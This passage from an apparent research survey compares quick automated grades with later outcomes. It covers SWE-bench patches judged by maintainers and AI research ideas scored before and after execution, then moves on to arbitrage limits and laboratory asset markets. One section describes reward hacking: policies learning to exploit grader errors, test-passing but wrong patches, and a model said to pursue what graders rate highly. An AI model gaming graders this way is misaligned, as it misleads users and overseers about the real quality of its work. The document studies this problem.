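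Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no answer key, the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It is high while answers still compete and drops as votes settle, before the average score visibly falls. They used it to reduce the rewards on unstable problems, give small rewards to common minority answers, and skip some updates once a contested vote had settled. For the Llama model, these changes cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised the average score over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%.

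The flip rate drops as a vote settles, whether the winning answer is right or wrong. Requiring stronger agreement has a similar limit. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only if the vote is clear enough, because weak majorities can amplify noise. A strict rule would exclude the example's opening vote of 0.40 against 0.30, but it would accept a wrong answer that began at 0.93. Only a check from outside the loop, such as a formal proof or a purchased label, would expose that mistake.

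## Automated graders checked against later outcomes: code and research ideas

Checking a maths answer against a key takes an instant. Evaluating a software patch or a research idea takes longer, because the patch has to satisfy the software's maintainers and the idea has to hold up in experiments. Developers and researchers therefore often use a quicker grade, such as automated tests or a reviewer's opinion of a proposal. A few studies have later obtained the slower result for work that already had the quick grade, much as Zhou used a hidden answer key to check the self-judging model.

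### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader counts the patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. In practice, a patch also needs a maintainer's approval before it is merged into the software. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

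METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to review it almost exactly as they normally would. But it told them to ignore the usual rule that a patch should come with its own tests. This favoured the agents, because nobody had told them to write any.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that had already passed review and been merged into the projects, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about small fixes.

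To allow for this noise, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate was about 23%. On the adjusted figures, more than 40% of the passing patches were not good enough to merge. METR summarizes this share as roughly half.

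The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Suppose instead that they accept good patches with probability g and bad ones with probability b. If a share q of the patches are good, the acceptance rate is m = b + (g − b)q, so

q = (m − b)/(g − b)

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests (m = 0.39). If they accept 68% of good patches (g = 0.68) and, as METR assumes, no bad ones (b = 0), then 57% of the patches that passed were good. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, the share drops to 50%. These estimates could also be too low, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and judged them leniently, which would make the 68% baseline too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same relation to correct an AI judge's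 verdicts with a small number of human labels.

Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches had more serious problems that tests are supposed to catch: they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that didn't work properly. They accepted only slightly more patches from its successor, Claude Opus 4, though many of its patches failed only on quality where the earlier model's had failed the tests. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

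METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR is confident that a large gap exists but could not establish whether it was growing. It estimated that the gap grew by 9.6 points a year across all five models, and by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it left out GPT-5, which was not the best model at its release.

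The study measures how much a reader would overestimate these models by taking the benchmark score at face value. It doesn't show the most they could do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

Tests can also reject good work. METR assumed they never did, after a small check in which maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The tests for one problem require a function with a specific name, which a correct solution doesn't need, so many valid solutions fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, not to define what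 every correct solution must do. These mistaken rejections partly offset the overvaluation in the average score, but they don't make any single verdict more reliable.

### Research ideas before and after execution

A maintainer can review a patch in an afternoon, but testing whether a research idea works can take months, so most evaluations of AI-generated ideas only ask people or other models to judge the proposal. In one such evaluation, experts scored ideas for research on language models and gave higher scores to those from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to those from human researchers.

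In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that evaluation, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. Each participant named the topics they knew and then received an idea at random. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

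| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas' early lead was not real, but it leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

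The human ideas serve as a control. If the second group of reviewers had been harsher, or if ideas always score lower after real experiments, the human scores should have dropped as well. They hardly changed, except for the overall score, which fell by 0.63, compared with 1.98 for the AI ideas.

Because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, regardless of their scores, the fall in the AI scores can't be the result of having picked the highest ones. Researchers normally carry out the ideas that already look good. Because of the optimizer's curse, the scores of those ideas would fall after execution even if the reviewers were unbiased. Nobody would find out whether the ideas that looked poor had been underrated, just as diners don't find out whether they misjudged a restaurant they never go back to. In this study, ideas that had looked poor also got their hundred hours of work.

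It also let them compare early and late scores for ideas that had looked poor as well as those that had looked promising. The correlation was weak in most cases. For AI ideas it was moderately negative on excitement, so the proposals that had most excited reviewers tended to be the less exciting ones after somebody had tried them. With 24 ideas, that could easily be chance, but a score used to decide what to work on should ideally correlate positively with the later score.

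The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before execution, they often assumed an idea would work when they judged it, and some said so. Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had rarely mentioned before. Six of the 24 AI ideas had also proposed having people evaluate the outputs, which was too expensive, so the participants used automatic scoring instead. None of the human ideas needed that change. For one of the six, a planned study with native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement score. But the results held when Si and colleagues excluded all six, so the dropped human evaluations explain only a small part of the decline.

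The later scores are still opinions, though they are about finished experiments. Participants also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. That could have hurt the AI projects, although reviewers rated the two groups almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model.

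### Expert opinion as the answer key

Most benchmarks can't spend a hundred hours on each idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used expert opinion to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

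Before any discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues outside the pair only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion, but stayed around chance for those held with weak or medium confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time.

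The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and every other model was statistically indistinguishable from chance. One cause was that models focused on how well each proposal answered the question it had been written for, although the instructions said not to. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

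In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over, since the models had no such discussion.

However, nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record only what experts expected. Agreement between experts measures their accuracy only if their mistakes are unrelated. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 77% agreement implies that each is right 87% of the time. But two researchers who are each right only 60% of the time would also agree 77% of the time if their errors had a correlation of about 0.5, for instance because they had learned to like the same techniques. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases, and in the second, a model that agreed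 more often with the labels might just share the experts' mistakes.

The weak correlations that Si and colleagues found give some reason to worry about this, because their reviewers were also experts scoring unexecuted proposals. In TASTE, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or about 10 minutes per proposal.

Other benchmarks use something closer to an outcome. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write proposals from the research literature as it stood in 2025, then compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The publications are independent of any grader, but proposals are scored on how closely they resemble what people did, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

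*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models on experimental results. A model designs experiments one after another on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent runs them. The score depends on how much compute the model needs to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This doesn't contradict the results of TASTE, which tested earlier models on a different skill. Experiments designed for a given problem can be run within days, whereas the value of a safety proposal may depend on how AI systems behave years from now. Models have passed human experts on a part of research judgement that can be tested against results, but how they compare on the rest depends on labels that nobody has checked.

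### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

The ideas in Si and colleagues' study were overrated even though nobody had trained a model to impress those reviewers. Training against a grader can make the grader's errors much more common, but if the errors are random, they mostly slow learning.

Even random errors make training less effective. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned to write code from graders that made random mistakes. The model scored 20.8 with a clean grader. With two noisy graders that separated right from wrong equally well, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Models also differ in how many errors they tolerate. In the study where one model tolerated wrong rewards on 40% of the questions, a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

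Grader errors tied to some feature of the answer can do far more damage than random ones. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a model on reasoning tasks with known answers and planted errors in the grader. Random errors slowed the model's learning. But when the grader accepted any answer with a particular, easily produced feature, the model learned to produce that feature, and its real success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With a different feature, the success rate plateaued at 64.3%. When the grader rewarded a feature only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

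The damage depended on how often the model produced the feature at the start, multiplied by the extra reward it earned. Suppose honest attempts succeed 70% of the time and answers with the feature are always wrong. If the grader accepts all answers with the feature, they earn an average reward of 1, against 0.7 for honest attempts, so training favours them. If it accepts half, they earn 0.5 and training discourages them. On a harder task where honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, that 0.5 would be enough for training to favour them. The grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to the damage, because a feature present in 1% of answers adds almost nothing to the error rate before training but can be in nearly every answer afterwards.

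Some grading errors are consistent but hard to exploit beyond the problem where they occur. If the tests for one programming problem miss a bug, a policy can get reward for code that contains it, perhaps only on that problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate problems stayed about the same.

It isn't clear which kind of error dominates in SWE-bench. In another study from the same survey, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled problems with repeated attempts, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. A policy in training also makes many attempts, so it could presumably find such patches too. But this doesn't establish that one trick works across many problems, which would make it spread. The rejections for code quality suggest a more ordinary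 problem. Tests don't measure quality, so training a policy only on tests doesn't reward improving it.

Research proposals seem more exposed than code to uncorrected grading errors. A proposal can promise an expensive study with human participants in one sentence, and reviewers who never see the study carried out may reward the promise. A model trained on such reviews could learn to include one in every proposal. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past projects to predict how well new ideas will work, and using its predictions as a reward. That would tie the reward to outcomes, but only those of past projects, and a policy trained on it could drift away from ideas like those, as with any fixed reward model.

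Deployed models have drawn similar complaints. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's latest model, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the model seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, and it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

Nearly all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey were measured on fixed sets of answers, but a policy in training soon produces answers unlike those. In one of the few studies that varied which model wrote the answers, a reference-free judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. METR's gap may likewise have changed for the models released since late 2025, and measuring the change would require a new round of reviews by maintainers.

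## Share prices with and without a date of convergence

An investor who thinks a share price is too high can bet against it, while a software maintainer who thinks a benchmark score is too high can only say so. Many people make a living from such bets, which can correct overvaluation before any payoff arrives. Whether they do depends on how long the investor has to wait and how much the wait costs.

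To bet against a share, a trader sells it short, which means she borrows it, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, she keeps the difference. In arbitrage, she buys an asset and sells short a nearly identical one that costs more, so she gains if the two prices converge, whatever happens to the market as a whole. In textbooks, arbitrage carries no risk, needs no capital and keeps prices close to fundamental value.

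### Being right and running out of money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how arbitrage can fail even in a simple trade. Suppose two identical contracts for German government bonds cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, he collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, that exchange demands another 5,000 marks immediately. The two prices must still meet when the contracts expire, but if he can't find the money, he has to close the trade at a loss before then.

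Most arbitrageurs manage other people's money. When a trade loses money, their investors see the loss but don't understand the trade well enough to tell bad luck from bad judgement, so they may withdraw their money just when the expected profit is largest. Shleifer and Vishny point out that withdrawing can be reasonable given what the investors know.

Their model has an asset worth V, which pessimistic traders push down by S. Arbitrageurs spend F on it, and the price is V − S + F. If they invest everything in the first period, the money they have in the second is

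F₂ = F₁ − a·F₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. When a is 1, the arbitrageurs lose only what the trade loses. When a is higher, investors also withdraw money after a loss.

Suppose V is 100, S is 30 and the arbitrageurs invest 20, so the price is 90. Then S rises to 40. If the arbitrageurs still had 20, the price would fall to 80. With a = 1 it falls to 77, and with a = 2 it falls to 72, because each drop in price removes some of the money supporting it. In the third period everyone learns the true value and the price returns to 100, but by then some of the arbitrageurs' money has gone. Arbitrageurs who foresee this may hold back cash at the start, which leaves more of the original error in place. Short sellers face the same problem when an asset is overpriced.

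### Shares in the same cash flows

Nobody can observe a share's fundamental value, so it is usually hard to prove that a price is wrong. Twin shares avoid this difficulty. They exist when two companies in different countries agree to run their businesses as one and divide the cash flows in a fixed ratio, but each keeps its own shareholders and stock exchange listing. Royal Dutch and Shell worked this way from 1907 to 2005. After allowing for the ratio, the two shares should cost the same, whatever the business is worth.

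De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, studied all 12 pairs that existed for at least a year between 1980 and 2002. The table includes the two oldest pairs and those with the smallest and largest average gaps. The sign of a gap shows which twin was more expensive.

| Pair | Average size of gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Dutch/Shell | 10.0% | −36.2% to +19.8% |
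| Unilever (Dutch and British) | 9.0% | −39.1% to +29.1% |
| Rio Tinto (Australian and British) | 4.1% | −16.4% to +11.3% |
| Zürich Allied/Allied Zürich | 11.9% | +1.4% to +21.0% |

These are logarithmic differences, so at Unilever's extreme of 39.1% the cheaper share cost about a third less than the other. Every pair had a gap above 15% at some point.

Differences in taxes, currencies or company rules, which could make one twin worth more, do not seem to fully explain the price gaps. Seven of the pairs also traded in the United States, in dollars and at the same hours, and their gaps there were almost the same as in their home markets. The contracts between the twins rarely changed, while the gaps varied widely and changed sign in ten of the 12 pairs. Each twin also tended to move with its home stock market, which suggests that local investors' moods affected the price. De Jong and colleagues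 could not rule out that doubts about the contracts contributed to the gaps, though they found no sign of them in the legal and financial literature.

A gap between the prices proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Owners of both twins receive real payoffs, but these correct the error very slowly. Suppose one twin costs 100, the other costs 110, and both pay a dividend of 4 a year. An investor with 110 can buy either one expensive share, which pays 4 a year, or 1.1 cheap shares, which pay 4.40. The extra 0.40 a year takes 25 years to add up to the price difference of 10.

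An owner of one twin share can't exchange it for the other, so an arbitrageur needs the prices to converge, and nothing forces them to. Where investors can make such an exchange, as with shares of a single company listed in two countries, earlier research found that price gaps were typically below 1%.

De Jong and colleagues simulated a trader who bought the cheaper twin and shorted the other whenever the gap exceeded 10%, and closed the position when the gap fell below 5%. With no time limit, all 112 trades made money after costs. At least half ended within a month, but the longest took about five years. When the trader instead opened positions at 5% and waited for the gap to fall to 1%, the longest wait was almost nine years.

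The result changed when the trader had to close every position after one month. Of the 288 trades under the first rule, 140 lost money, and the worst lost 24% of the trader's capital. A trader who had to report results every month would therefore have shown a loss on almost half of these trades, even though the same trades always made money without a time limit. That perfect record is somewhat inflated, because the simulation ignored any positions still open at the end of the data.

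### One trade through a widening gap

Suppose twins that should cost the same trade at $90 and $100. A trader buys 100 of the cheaper shares and shorts 90 of the expensive ones, so each side is worth $9,000. Under the American rules the simulation used, she must put up half the value of each side, or $9,000 in total. After that, her own capital must stay above 25% of the value of the shares she owns plus 30% of those she has shorted.

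Both prices then rise, but the expensive twin rises faster.

| | Cheaper twin | Expensive twin | Trader's capital | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $90 | $100 | $9,000 | $4,950 |
| Gap widens | $110 | $160 | $5,600 | $7,070 |
| Gap closes | $130 | $130 | $10,300 | $6,760 |

In the second row, she has gained $2,000 on the shares she owns and lost $5,400 on the ones she shorted. Her capital is $1,470 below the minimum, so her broker makes a margin call, a demand for more money. If she can pay, she keeps the whole position and ends with a profit of $1,300, before interest and fees.

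If she can't pay, she has to close about a fifth of the position when prices are worst for her, and she ends with a profit of only $323. If her investors see the loss and demand all their money back, she closes everything and loses $3,400, or 38% of her capital. She was right about the twins in all three cases. Her forced purchases of the expensive share would also push its price up, at least slightly.

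The widening in this example is close to what happened at Unilever, where the gap grew from 10.2% in January 1980 to 39.1% in August 1981. It did not fall below 5% until May 1983.

### Six pairs announce a date

Six of the 12 pairs later decided to merge their two shares into one. Once a pair announced this, an arbitrageur knew the gap would almost certainly close within months. De Jong and colleagues measured the gaps just before and after each announcement.

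| Pair | Gap before | Gap one day later |
|---|---|---|
| ABB | 12.3% | 5.6% |
| Dexia | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Zürich Allied/Allied Zürich | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Merita/Nordbanken | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| SmithKline Beecham | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Fortis | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Fortis had almost no price gap left to close, and SmithKline Beecham had a small one. The remaining gaps at ABB and SmithKline Beecham were in the direction expected from special payments that the companies promised to some shareholders. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), a study of the same six announcements, suggests that convergence was also incomplete because shareholders still had to approve the plans.

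In that study, after allowing for general market movements, the cheaper twins rose by an average of 3.0% on the day of the announcement and the more expensive ones fell by 1.6%. So the announcements seem to have corrected both undervaluation and overvaluation, although some companies published good profit figures at the same time, which could have lifted both twins.

Although the payoff was still weeks or months away, a credible date was enough to narrow the price gap, because traders no longer faced an open-ended wait to profit from it. By contrast, if a reward model's developers announced an audit for next month, its scores would stay the same until somebody used the results.

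The announcements are an imperfect experiment because the companies chose to unify, and four of the six said they wanted to get rid of the price differences. More seriously, merging the shares removes both the uncertain wait and any real differences between the twins, such as tax treatment, so the gaps would have closed even if investors had been pricing those differences correctly. The case for a mistake depends on how quickly the prices converged and on the earlier evidence that taxes, currencies and contracts did not explain the gaps.

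### Palm and 3Com

A known date doesn't help if traders can't bet on prices converging. On 2 March 2000, 3Com, a maker of computer network equipment, sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public. Palm made hand-held computers, and investors were very keen to own it. 3Com planned to give the remaining Palm shares to its own shareholders in a spin-off before the end of the year. Shareholders would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held.

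Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, compared the prices at the end of the first day:

- Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97
- price of one 3Com share: $81.81
- implied value of everything else 3Com owned: −$63.16 per share

The share prices of 3Com and Palm implied that 3Com's business outside Palm was worth about −$22 billion, even though that business was profitable and 3Com held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Newspapers discussed the anomaly the day after Palm's shares began trading, but it lasted about two months.

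The obvious trade was to buy one 3Com share and short 1.525 Palm shares, but few Palm shares were available to borrow. 3Com could not lend its 95%, individual investors held many of the rest, and brokers and institutions generally agreed not to lend shares right after a company went public. Short sales equalled 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares at the first count and 45% a month later. By July they reached 148%, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it again. As short selling grew, the implied value of the rest of 3Com rose and eventually turned positive.

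Option prices provide a second estimate of Palm's value. A trader can imitate a short sale by buying a put, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and selling a call, which gives someone else the right to buy at that price. Two weeks after Palm's initial public offering, a trader could effectively short Palm this way at $39.12, when the share cost $55.25. Lamont and Thaler concluded that Palm was overpriced, rather than that 3Com was underpriced. They found five similar cases, all involving technology companies, among 18 planned spin-offs between 1996 and 2000.

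The cost of short selling explains why sceptics couldn't bring the price down, but not why anyone bought Palm. Some buyers probably didn't know about the cheaper alternatives. Others may have planned to sell to someone more optimistic within days, so the spin-off months later would hardly have mattered to them. About 19% of Palm's public shares changed hands on an average day in the first few weeks, which fits such short horizons. Economists have since varied traders' horizons in laboratory markets.

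### Borrowing fees and doubts about the spin-off

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that the prices were consistent. An owner of a public Palm share could lend it to short sellers for a large fee, but 3Com couldn't lend the Palm shares it held, so those shares were worth less. If a public share costs $100 and its owner can earn $28 in fees before the spin-off, a share held by 3Com is worth $72.

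With an annual fee rate of δ and T years until the spin-off, their formula is

3Com's price = rest of 3Com + 1.525 × Palm's price × e^(−δT)

A higher fee or a later spin-off reduces the value of the Palm shares inside 3Com. Cherkes and colleagues estimated this effect from mid-March option prices, which gave an implied value of $7.35 a share for the rest of 3Com.

The first day is harder to explain. To raise the implied value of the rest of 3Com even to zero, δT has to be at least 0.57. With the spin-off planned for nine months later, that would require a fee of about 76% a year. One large broker's records show fees of about 25% from early April to early May and about 50% afterwards. At a fee of 35%, investors would have had to expect to wait more than a year and a half for the spin-off.

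Investors had reasons to doubt the spin-off would happen, since 3Com needed a favourable tax ruling and its board could cancel the plan. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002), in *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, examined 82 cases in which a company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30% of them, the link between the two companies ended before the gap closed. But to match how 3Com's and Palm's share prices moved together on the first day, Cherkes and colleagues assume possible spin-off dates ranging from about five months to more than eight years away. The match is weak evidence for their explanation because they fit three unknown quantities to a single estimate.

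The best evidence comes from 8 May, when 3Com announced after trading closed that it had received the tax ruling and would distribute the Palm shares on 27 July, months earlier than planned. The next day 3Com rose from $43.69 to $48.25, while Palm fell from $32.25 to $29.13, even though 3Com still owned 95% of Palm. The implied value of the rest of 3Com rose from −$5.49 to +$3.83 a share. The earlier date meant that Palm's owners could collect fees for lending their shares for fewer months, and that 3Com's owners had less doubt about the distribution. 3Com also announced a plan to buy back $1 billion of its own shares, which may have contributed to its rise.

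This is the same pattern as with the twin shares, and both sides of the debate can accept it. They disagree about whether it was rational to own Palm shares without lending them, as someone always must. Cherkes and colleagues show that such an owner could have been rational if, for example, she saw a 30% chance that the spin-off would fail and expected failure to destroy 57% of the value of holding Palm through 3Com. They admit that outsiders may not find such beliefs reasonable. Doubts about the spin-off also can't explain why she didn't use options to get the equivalent of a Palm share for 23% less, since the options didn't depend on the spin-off.

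The fees came from people betting that Palm would fall. If fundamental value includes only the payments the company itself will make, Palm was overvalued even if every lender acted rationally.

### Which errors last in a market

Anyone with cash can buy a share that looks too cheap, but betting against one that looks too expensive requires a lender, a fee and enough capital to cover losses if the price rises. Overvaluation should therefore last longer than undervaluation. Brav, Heaton and Li (2010) found evidence for this in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*. They compared shares whose prices varied a lot for reasons specific to the company, which makes arbitrage riskier, with shares whose prices varied less. Limits to arbitrage helped explain why some groups of shares were overvalued, but not why others were undervalued.

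This is the opposite of the hot stove effect. A diner who overrates a restaurant finds out at the next meal, but an investor who overrates a share can sell it before any disappointing result arrives.

Limits to arbitrage make overpricing harder to correct, but short sellers sometimes succeed anyway. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2014) describes traders with little capital who spent heavily on researching overvalued companies and then bet their own money against them. They made a profit and helped to correct the prices, despite severe obstacles to short selling.

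### Anomalies and company news

Twin shares and spin-offs are rare, but *Anomalies and News* (Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff, 2017) provides evidence about ordinary shares. It uses 97 anomalies, characteristics that predicted share returns in published research. For instance, companies whose sales had grown quickly tended to have low returns later, perhaps because investors had expected the growth to continue.

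Every month from 1979 to 2013, the researchers gave each share a point for every anomaly that predicted a high return and took one away for every anomaly that predicted a low return. They then compared returns on days with and without company news. A score of 10 went with an extra return of 0.038% on days without news and 0.255%, more than six times as much, on days when the company announced its earnings. On days with other company news, the extra return was about 50% higher than on days without news.

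An earnings announcement is a partial resolution signal because it reports how much the company earned but doesn't settle what a share is worth. If investors were too optimistic about some companies and too pessimistic about others, their mistakes should shrink on the day they see the figures. The effect appeared in both directions, with low-scoring shares falling and high-scoring ones rising. Between announcements, a shareholder is in a similar position to a trader in a prediction market that is far from settlement.

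The first of two main rival explanations is that high-scoring shares are riskier on announcement days, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. Engelberg and colleagues compared shares with similar scores on the same day, some with an announcement and some without, to remove any general change in the reward for taking risk. The effect remained. It also remained when they allowed each group's exposure to market movements, or to the anomalies' common movements, to change on announcement days.

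Some other kind of risk that wasn't measured could still explain the returns, but it would have to raise the required return on some shares nearly ninefold for a single day and then disappear. Professional analysts' earnings forecasts were also too high for low-scoring companies and too low for high-scoring ones. Risk might explain an unusual return, but it is hard to see how it would bias earnings forecasts.

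The second rival explanation is data mining. Researchers who test thousands of characteristics will find some that were associated with high returns by luck. These chance associations would also look strongest on announcement days, because share prices move most then. Engelberg and colleagues confirmed this by sorting shares by their actual return for the month, which nobody could have known in advance. Shares with high monthly returns had earned an especially large part of them on announcement days. The same problem affects the evidence from analysts, since a characteristic associated with high returns by luck will probably also be associated with better-than-expected earnings.

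They therefore repeated the tests while controlling for each share's return over the month, and still found the effect. They also tested each anomaly using only the years after the data in its original study ended, so that luck in the original data couldn't inflate the results. Returns were still about 5.6 times higher on announcement days, and the anomalies still predicted analysts' errors. These tests show that data mining can't explain the whole effect, but they don't measure how much it does explain.

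With the monthly return held constant, the announcement effect was about four times as strong among smaller companies as among larger ones. Arbitrage costs more in small companies' shares, so larger pricing errors can build up there before the announcement.

A company usually reports earnings only four times a year, so at a score of 10 those days bring an extra return of about 1%, compared with roughly 9.5% from the other 248 or so trading days. If the anomalies are mistakes by investors, most of the correction happens between earnings reports.

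## Laboratory markets in which traders do or do not receive the payoff

In a laboratory market, experimenters create a share, fix the payments it will make and let people trade it for real money. They therefore know its fundamental value, and they can control how long each trader holds it and whether the trader ever receives that value. With Palm shares, nobody could know the value for certain or control how long investors held them.

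### A share with fifteen dividends

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) is the source of the standard design. At the end of each of 15 trading periods (30 in some markets), every share pays the same random dividend, and all the traders know the odds. Suppose the dividend is 0 or 20 points with equal probability, and the share is worthless after the last dividend.

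| Period | Dividends still to come | Fundamental value | Most the share could still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 150 | 300 |
| 5 | 11 | 110 | 220 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 120 |
| 15 | 1 | 10 | 20 |

Traders can work out these values by backward induction, starting from the last period. In period 15 the share has one dividend left, worth 10 on average. A buyer in period 14 gets a dividend and then owns a share worth 10, so she should pay 20. Repeating this step back to period 1 gives a value of 150.

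Each step assumes that the next period's traders will reason the same way. A trader who doubts this might pay 130 in period 5 for a share worth 110, because she expects to sell it for 140 in period 6. The dividends will arrive on schedule, but she doesn't plan to own the share by then.

In 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Smith and colleagues found that the change in price from one period to the next roughly followed

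price change = −(expected dividend) + b × (bids − offers in the previous period)

where b is positive. In the example, the price would fall by 10 when bids equalled offers, exactly as the value does. When bids outnumbered offers, it would fall more slowly or rise. They took the extra bids as a sign that traders were hoping to resell at a profit.

Bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. In later studies of this kind, prices usually came close to fundamental value by the third time the same group traded in the same market. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, concluded that only experience shared by the whole group had reliably produced this result. That makes sense if the bubble depends on resale, because a trader who has been through a crash may still hope to find a more optimistic buyer, but such a buyer is harder to find when all the possible buyers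 went through it too.

### When the payoff is somebody's prediction

Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, varied whether traders received the payoff. In the long-horizon sessions, traders kept their shares to maturity and collected a final payment drawn at random from a distribution they knew. In the short-horizon sessions, trading stopped before the shares matured, and the experimenters paid traders a price based on predictions of the market price by other people in the laboratory.

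Prices converged to fundamental value in the long-horizon sessions. In the short-horizon sessions, the dividends determined neither the level nor the path of prices. Traders in those sessions tended to form expectations by forward induction, projecting from past events instead of reasoning back from the end.

Backward induction needs a known value to start from. If a share will pay 100 at the end, a buyer has a reason to pay about 100 whatever anyone else thinks. If the share will pay whatever the predictors say, she should pay what she expects them to say, but they are trying to guess what she and the other traders will pay. Prices of 40, 100 and 400 are all consistent with this. Some prediction markets have the same problem because they pay traders according to other traders' reports.

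A small true payoff would change this, at least in principle. Suppose the final payment is a mixture, with weight w on the true value V and the rest on the predicted price. If everyone predicts correctly, the price P must satisfy

P = wV + (1 − w)P

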